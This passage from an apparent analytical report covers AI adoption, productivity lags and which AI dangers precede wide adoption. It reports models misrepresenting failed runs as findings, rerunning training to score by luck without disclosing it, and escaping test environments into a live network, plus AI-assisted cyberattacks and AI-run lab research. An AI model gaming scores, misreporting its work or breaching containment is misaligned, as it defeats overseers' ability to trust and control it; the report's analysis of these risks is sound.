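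Finally, much of the learning is local. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, but knowledge of how a particular plant works is harder to transfer. The economist Steven Levitt and co-authors studied a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to change the production line. A second factory would have had different problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues open their paper with a similar remark by Alexander Kleiner, who left academia for the robot maker iRobot in 2014. Kleiner recalled that published results mostly came from a handful of test environments, while the company's robots had to work in millions of homes.

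### What would shorten the delay

Cheap delivery helps shorten the delay for AI. Electricity needed a wire to every building, but a firm with an internet connection can start using a new model the day it comes out. In the 2021 survey, plants that spent more on cloud computing used more AI, while owning more computers and servers made no difference. But getting the technology is only the first step, as it was with cheap computers.

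New firms have no old plant or routines to dismantle. In the comparison of 2012 with 2017, younger firms gained from AI and older ones lost, with the estimated dividing line at about 13 years of age. That estimate is imprecise, but the direction agrees with the results for old plants. How much new firms shorten the lag for a whole economy depends on how easily they can take business from old ones. A software start-up can do that in a few years, but new firms don't build competing electricity grids.

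The most important difference from earlier technologies may be that AI can do some of the integration itself. Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, clean up the data and draft the training manual. Suppose AI did half of the redesign work in the invented firm, so that building the same intangible capital took 5, 10 and 5 units instead of 10, 20 and 10. Output would fall to a low of 92.5 instead of 82.5, and it would pass its starting level in year 3 instead of year 4. The factory data don't show how realistic this is, because the AI they cover could not do this kind of work. AI also can't supply a regulator's approval or a union's agreement, so those would account for a growing share of the remaining delay.

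Rapid improvement in AI could lengthen the delay. If each new generation of AI makes the last redesign obsolete, firms will either keep paying for new redesigns or wait until the technology settles down.

### Telling a delayed payoff from a failed one

People can use a J-curve to explain away any disappointing technology. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that the gains won't appear until companies stop cutting costs and start building. That may be true, but any number of bad years could pass without disproving it. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects a small payoff instead of a late one, because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Frey points out that American output per hour grew by only 0.2% over the year to late 2025, after a correction for how intensively firms used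 their workers and machines. Either a delay or a failure would produce growth that slow.

If the invented firm's redesign had been useless, its output would have gone from 100 to 90, 80, 90 and back to 100. In year 2 it would have produced 80 units, compared with 82.5 under the successful redesign, a difference that would be hard to spot in real data. Even a rebound proves little, since output would still have grown by 12.5% in year 3 as people returned to their normal work. The level of output after the spending stops does distinguish the two cases, because it is 110 with the successful redesign and 100 with the useless one.

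Analysts can check sooner whether firms are making the investment at all. In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could explain why American growth was 0.55 percentage points a year lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. An explanation based on AI would have required about $107 billion of uncounted investment in 2017. Companies had visibly invested $26 to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so uncounted investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount, which they considered plausible. Visible investment had been several times smaller a few years before, so they thought AI was unlikely to explain much of the earlier shortfall.

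*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the share-price method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, intangible investment hid up to 1.6 percentage points of productivity growth in 2019. The effect was much smaller in Britain, France and Germany, and Japan's curve was nearly flat. Productivity grew slowly in all five countries in the 2010s, so a J-curve can't explain the slow growth in all of them. If the estimates are right, firms in Europe and Japan can expect little deferred payoff, because they never made most of the investment.

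The earliest adopters should also recover first, and firms that already have the complements should suffer least. The factory data show that having complements helps, but they do not yet show a full recovery. Reversals would be evidence of failure, especially among firms that had given the technology several years. McElheran and colleagues mention the Swedish company Klarna, which replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor.

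American output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but this doesn't settle whether AI is raising productivity. Bounfour and colleagues think the pickup is the return on earlier digital investment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also attribute it mostly to causes older than generative AI, and they judge generative AI's own effect to be small so far. The economist Ilian Mihov, whom 冯 interviewed, calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026. Somebody who believes in the J-curve could accept Mihov's figure as the initial dip that the curve predicts.

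In the same article, Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, says he thinks perhaps 10% of firms already get large gains from AI and most have hardly begun to use it. He thinks others have become less productive because they have hired people to work out what to do with it. If those firms are on a J-curve, they will eventually need fewer people for that work and will produce more than they did before the hiring. If they still need as many people in several years, the hiring was a running cost.

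## How fast AI is being adopted and what slows it

Furman's figure of 10% is an impression, and surveys don't show whether it is right, because their estimates of AI adoption range from under 10% to over 50%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the surveys count as adoption. A company that pays for a chatbot, an employee who asks it one question a week and a hospital that lets AI adjust drug doses can all count as adopters, but only the hospital has had to change how it works.

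### Invention, products, adoption and diffusion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four things that people tend to conflate. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require new laws, new norms and changes to how firms are organised.

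Narayanan's slide presentation on the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to write simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, which the slides call adaptation, software would be made to fit each person.

Each stage of adoption moves at a different speed. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a product has to work reliably, and users take time to learn what it is good for. Changes to institutions are the least predictable, because many people have to agree to them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in not modernising it.

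They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay looks at tools that predict crime, insurance risk and child abuse, and finds that nearly all use decades-old statistical methods, mostly simple regression. It also describes a sepsis early-warning tool from the health-records company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals have good reason to move slowly after an experience like that. But these examples concern systems that an institution formally installs. A doctor can ask a chatbot a question on a phone without anyone's approval, and the essay gives little evidence about how fast that kind of use spreads.

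Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument rests on the claim that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They add that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 began to agree with them, since neither a weak release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. Only evidence about deployment bears on this part of their argument, so adoption figures are unusually important.

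### Replies to the essay

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say it doesn't, because they think the external limits would remain. The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answers that evolution never selected humans for forecasting and is unlikely to have brought them near the maximum possible skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, not because of their biology, and that better AI improves those tools too. That is a fair answer about well-equipped experts, but it doesn't show that institutions would keep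 their present pace if AI could do most of the work of changing them.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because fast and slow curves can look the same early on. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects systems that can replace people in much of human endeavour within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. A review in the law journal Jotwell is more favourable to the phrase, but predicts that people will misread it and notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

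A more practical weakness is that the thesis is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI should be external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Slow diffusion in hospitals or power stations depends on regulators and managers continuing to insist on it. The claim that harm comes with deployment is also less reassuring if one deployer is enough to cause the harm, as with some kinds of misuse or with AI that a laboratory uses internally.

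### What each survey counts as use

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. Until late 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, and about 10% said yes that September. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no. After the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 17% within a few months, but little of that increase can have been new adoption.

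Surveys of workers give higher figures. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in August 2025 that 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI for any purpose and 37% used it for work. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board compared many surveys in early 2025 and found that 20% to 40% of workers used AI at work, while estimates for firms ranged from 5% to 40%.

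Weighting explains much of the difference. Most firms are tiny, so a survey that weights every firm equally mostly measures adoption at tiny firms. Consider a hypothetical economy with 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500. Five of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI. A third of the workers in those firms use it. A tenth of workers at the other firms also use it, on their own accounts and without telling anyone. Users spend 5% of their working time with it.

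| Measure in the invented economy | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI | 11% |
| Share of workers employed by a firm that uses AI | 56% |
| Share of workers who use AI themselves | 23% |
| Share of all working hours spent using AI | about 1% |

All four numbers are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as the adoption rate. The first is closest to what the Census Bureau publishes. The last is the most informative about economic effects because it reflects depth of use as well as the number of users.

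Generative AI assists a small but rising share of work hours. Narayanan's slides give an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, along with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming later put the share of hours at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. The share of people using AI at work grew only from 33% to 37% in the year to August 2025, so most of the growth in hours probably came from existing users using it more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also gives 5.7%, but as the share of work tasks that were AI-assisted at the end of 2025. The match suggests that Todd's figure comes from the same survey, in which case it measures hours, not tasks.

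Bick and colleagues estimated from workers' own reports that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours, which is different from the share of hours spent using it. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI, and the time saved adds to output only if workers spend it producing something.

Data from AI companies show that much of this use is shallow. OpenAI found a sevenfold difference between heavy and typical users, and the newsletter reports that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after they appeared. GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that within days the share of users who used reasoning on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. No customer had reorganised anything in that time. Users had previously had to choose reasoning from a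 menu, a product-stage obstacle that OpenAI could remove overnight.

### Signs of speed

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, about 40% of adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached about 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out how many hours people use each technology and the price of a computer in the 1980s. The objection seems right, though limited. Someone who spent a month's wages on a computer had committed to it more than someone who tries a free chatbot.

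Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption, because paying customers have decided that the product is worth something. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) by July 2026. Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September. Todd notes that superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year.

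Epoch AI finds that the price of AI is falling by a factor of 13 each year, or about 92%. By comparison, computer prices fell by about 21% a year over four decades. When revenue rises while prices fall this fast, the amount of AI that customers use must be growing much faster than the revenue.

Still, $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and it measures customers' spending rather than their gains. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global, who sees no financial return from AI in corporate America outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. Todd is far more bullish about AI but agrees that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. Both observations are compatible with the revenue figures, since customers may be overpaying or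 may be in the early part of a J-curve, before the gains arrive.

### Slow organisations or inadequate models

Tests on real work suggest that AI has had a limited effect on the economy in large part because it cannot yet do most office work, not only because firms are slow to use it.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which the centre built with Scale Labs from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a file, so a client can use AI for it without reorganising the company, and workplace habits or legal caution can't explain a failure on the test.

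The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Import AI (2026) reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. The best success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, but the best model still failed on about five in six projects.

In the October 2026 round of its tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models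 it was testing. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer drew a simple one.

Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for firms that hope to use one model to check another.

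The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks may not reliably measure what a model can do in an office. If they overstate it, some of the apparent gap between capability and use comes from mismeasuring capability. Some of the models' shortfall may also be an elicitation gap, since a better scaffold might have got more out of them.

Epoch is close to an ideal adopter because its staff study AI for a living and wanted to know whether it could do their jobs. When such an organisation can't hand over its work, the reason is mostly that the models aren't good enough. But Epoch's work is unusually open-ended, and it set a high standard by requiring output that needs no human correction. A bank with thousands of routine letters to write might find today's models good enough and still take years to approve their use.

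Hong and colleagues argue that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix every mistake. Suppose an employer accepts a job only if it meets all ten of its requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, about one job in 75 is acceptable. The share rises to one in seven at 82%, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real requirements are not independent and the last ones are often the hardest. But they show how steady improvement in a model can produce almost no automation for a long time and then a great deal within a few releases.

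One of Epoch's tasks has already crossed that line. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in most of the economy, better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. The chart task is weak evidence for deciding between these views, because Epoch is a small research group and nobody outside it had to agree to the change. Better evidence would come from large, regulated employers, once models can plainly do some of their routine tasks without correction.

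The remaining faults are also getting harder to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still uneven, with faults that are no longer simple errors or inventions. A manager can teach staff to catch invented citations, but catching a plausible analysis that misses the main point takes an expert, whose time the firm hoped to save. Mollick's definition also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

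The models' own shortcomings explain most of the gap for whole projects done without supervision. For assistance, users and organisations account for more of it than the models do. Millions of people pay for models that can save them time, and most use only a fraction of what they pay for. In response, OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations, and so pays for some of the complementary investment itself.

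### How much of the historical lag carries over

Generative AI has clearly gained users faster than older technologies such as electricity, which took decades to reach most American homes. It reached more than half of American adults in under three years, through devices and internet connections they already had.

Depth of use has grown more slowly than that, but still faster than in the precedents. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power 17 years after the Pearl Street power station opened, and AI was involved in 5.7% of American work hours less than three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two shares measure different things, since a motor did all the work of turning its machine, while a person still does most of the work in an AI-assisted hour. Counting from the first large language models would also add several years to AI's timeline. Even after allowing generously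 for both differences, AI's early growth looks several times faster. Whether that pace continues depends on models becoming reliable enough to work unsupervised, and results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that their reliability could change quickly.

There is no good evidence yet that AI is raising measured productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. Electricity took 25 years to reach its productivity surge, counting from 1894, and computers took about 14, even counting from the IBM PC of 1981. The lack of a clear gain so far is therefore consistent with either a long lag or a fairly short one. A large gain before the mid-2030s would be faster than both precedents. The delay is most likely to persist in hospitals, courts and power grids, where people need permission to use AI models however cheap or good they become.

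## Which dangers wait for wide adoption and which do not

Slow adoption delays some of AI's dangers for years and others hardly at all. A hospital needs approval from managers, regulators and insurers before it lets AI run part of its work, but somebody can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without asking anyone.

How long a danger is delayed depends on its complements, the things it requires besides a capable model. Each danger in the table has at least one complement that somebody has to supply.

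| Danger | What it needs besides a capable model | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Redesigned work across the economy | Most employers |
| Failure of critical services that rely on AI | Installation, then years of reliance | Hospitals, grid operators, banks |
| Cyberattack | Attack software, some skill, a neglected target | One group |
| Biological attack | Materials, equipment, hands-on laboratory skill | One group |
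| AI research that outruns safety work | Chips and research staff | One developer |
| Accident during testing | A test environment with a way out | One developer or evaluator |

Four of these dangers need only one adopter, so surveys of how many firms use AI are of little help in dating them.

### Unemployment and dependence

AI would cause mass unemployment only if employers across the economy replaced workers with it. To do that, they need models that complete work without correction, which are still rare, and then the kind of reorganisation that took factories decades. Each employer's decision removes a few jobs, so the harm would grow with adoption and show up in employment figures along the way.

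There are exceptions. A client who buys illustrations from a freelancer can switch to AI immediately without reorganising anything, so a freelance trade could collapse while total employment barely changed. Employers might also stop hiring trainees because they expect AI to do the work in a few years, so some of the harm would come before AI could do that work.

Critical services take longer still to become dangerous in this way, because they must first lose the ability to work without AI. A hospital that installed an AI triage system last month still has nurses who can do triage, but after ten years it may not. Suppliers could speed up adoption, however. Epic, which made the sepsis tool, already supplied hospitals with their record systems. If a company like this adds AI to its next update, hundreds of hospitals could come to rely on one model without each weighing the decision, and a fault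 in that model would then affect them all.

### Biological weapons

A single group could carry out a biological attack, but it would need materials and equipment, which no model can supply, and people with laboratory skill, much of which comes from practice.

How far AI can make up for missing skill is disputed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The precaution was sensible, but those test results are weak evidence that the models would provide that much help. A novice may be unable to carry out a procedure even when a model explains it correctly.

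The need for materials, equipment and a laboratory slows this danger down. It also gives governments a way to intervene besides regulating the model, because sellers of materials and equipment can check who is buying. But the delay doesn't depend on how many firms use AI, and it protects least against a state programme that already has a laboratory and trained staff. A better model could help such a programme in the week it is released.

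### The cyberattacks of 2026

Attackers who work entirely on computers need the fewest resources beyond the AI itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using scaffolds that let AI agents carry out an intrusion. Developers wrote these scaffolds so firms could test their own defences, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

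The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities a typical attacker would lack without them, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

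The lack of novelty is only partly reassuring. An attacker who can try a thousand organisations for what ten used to cost will find many that have neglected basic security. Such attacks don't have to wait for complementary investment, as electrification waited for new factories, because the unpatched servers they exploit already exist.

Officials took some time to see the change. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its marked rise to September. These statements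 don't strictly conflict, because attackers who switch from older tools to AI increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily increasing the total. Even so, anyone relying on the official picture in early November would have thought attackers were adopting AI more slowly than they were.

Some attackers may have gone further than the NCSC describes. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI conducted almost entirely. It adds that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen, a consultancy, urges the United States to speed up its own AI offence and defence, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as large.

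Tests give a better idea of what the strongest models could do for an attacker. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

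Less than eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation.

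The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of a security team matters a good deal because noise is the main handicap of the agents the NCSC has seen in real attacks, and the test did not penalise it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

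Attackers also seem to have a deployment gap. In the autumn, many were using cheap models to find old mistakes, even though far stronger models existed. The gap will narrow as open models improve, since attackers will hardly have to reorganise to use them.

The strongest models have improved more at building exploits, which are working methods of attacking a flaw, than at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the two skills and combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-building. It finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were partly right, because some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5,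 but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

Epoch found no such clear jump in models' ability to find flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, attackers could already find flaws cheaply, and building exploits was the scarcer skill.

### Accidents during testing

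Some of the year's most serious incidents involved no attacker or customer. Martin reports that models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gained access to real systems during security tests in the summer. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. The best-known case, in July, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

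These accidents need little more than a capable model, a task that involves attacking something, and a gap in the barrier around the test. Good elicitation also makes an accident more likely. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time, which also makes any escape more damaging. A less thorough test with a weak scaffold would be safer but would tell them less.

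Most of the models used basic means, so better isolation would probably have prevented many of the incidents. The Hugging Face case is more worrying because a model that finds unknown flaws may also find them in the software meant to contain it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that incidents of this kind will become more frequent and consequential as models improve. No deployment lag applies to them, because the danger begins when a developer first tests the model, which can be well before release. Whether a law covers that danger depends on when the law's duties start.

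### AI research inside laboratories

A developer can also use a model in its own research long before anyone outside has seen it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An AI developer can change how it works faster than almost any other employer because it makes the tool itself, employs people who understand it and needs no outside approval. One reason for caution is that the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI has found that models prefer their own output to better human work.

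AI has been much less impressive in experiments that leave the whole project to it. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them for a new post-training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

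Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck. This appeared only in passing in Fable 5's write-up and not at all in Sol's. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole problem.

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues that got a similar result with a different design. They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computation and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions.

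Anthropic's 26% figure is consistent with these failures. A model can lead a piece of work under supervision if someone else has chosen a sensible problem and will notice when the answer is wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes roughly this division of labour, in which agents write code and run experiments while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A laboratory working this way could go much faster even if no model could do research alone.

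Outside evidence suggests that this is happening, though the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an 11-week investigation, including interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

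The size of the speedup matters because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic already has. The evidence can't settle the question because the range is 1.1 to 2.9.

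Faster research is not itself a harm, but the AI Security Institute is concerned that it would bring forward abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse, possibly faster than anyone can measure them or develop safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

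The misleading write-ups point to a more ordinary problem. If people have to check everything an agent reports, the time they have for checking limits how much of its work they can use. A laboratory in a race may check less, and omissions like those Epoch's staff caught in an experiment could then go unnoticed in a safety test.

### Whether attackers adopt faster than defenders

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin reports that Chismon starts from a saying by the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. Automated tools do well when success is clear, as it is for an attacker whose program either works or doesn't, but a defender often can't tell whether a measure succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm,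 whereas a bad patch can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive step and answer for it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 firms use a program with a flaw. Its maker publishes a fix, and each day 5% of the firms that still have the flaw install it. The fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. If they need 30 days to build an exploit, about 215 firms are still exposed when the first attack arrives. If AI cuts that time to one day, 950 firms are still exposed. Doubling the daily patching rate to 10% would only reduce that number to 900.

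The NCSC said in May 2025 that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

Attackers face bottlenecks too. Developers restrict or monitor their strongest models, which leaves many attackers with open models or stolen access. After a break-in, criminals still have to collect a ransom and launder it, and spies have to make sense of what they took. The NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but probably not their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). These bottlenecks help to explain why attacks didn't surge as soon as AI-discovered flaws did, though the autumn figures suggest the delay was months, not years. They hold back states least, since states employ skilled hackers and don't need a ransom. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting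 Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and about 75% of them probably had links to state actors, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

Defenders also have advantages. They can search their own code with many agents at once and begin with uses that break nothing, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats. Cloud software also helps because the supplier can fix it for every customer in one step, which would replace 1,000 decisions with one in the invented example.

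Defenders can also get the strongest models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks.

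The model accounts for only part of this result. Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a code library that several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. For defence, it hardly matters whether the flaws were found because of the money or the model, as long as the fixes came out before attackers had comparable tools. In the invented example, a fix published while attackers still need 30 days leaves 215 firms exposed instead of 950.

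But early access mainly helps the companies that write software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Their customers still have to install the fixes, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. A large bank has staff to test and install such updates, but a small hospital may have only one person to do it, and some of its equipment may run on software that nobody updates any more.

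The head start is also short. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, ordinary progress would have caught up around November. Seven months is ample time for a software company to search its code but very little for a hospital to replace its equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. If the leading laboratories doubled their pace, the same technical lead would last three and a half months, but the hospital would still have to wait for next year's budget to replace its equipment.

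## How much capability is added after training

Attackers who can't get the strongest models can wait for a new release or improve a model they already have. How far they can get by improving one depends on how much capability can be added to a model after training.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Tests of AI models use different scales, so it's hard to say whether ten more points on a mathematics test is a bigger improvement than five more on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

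1. Train a model with C FLOP and measure its performance, p, on a test.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C FLOP and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

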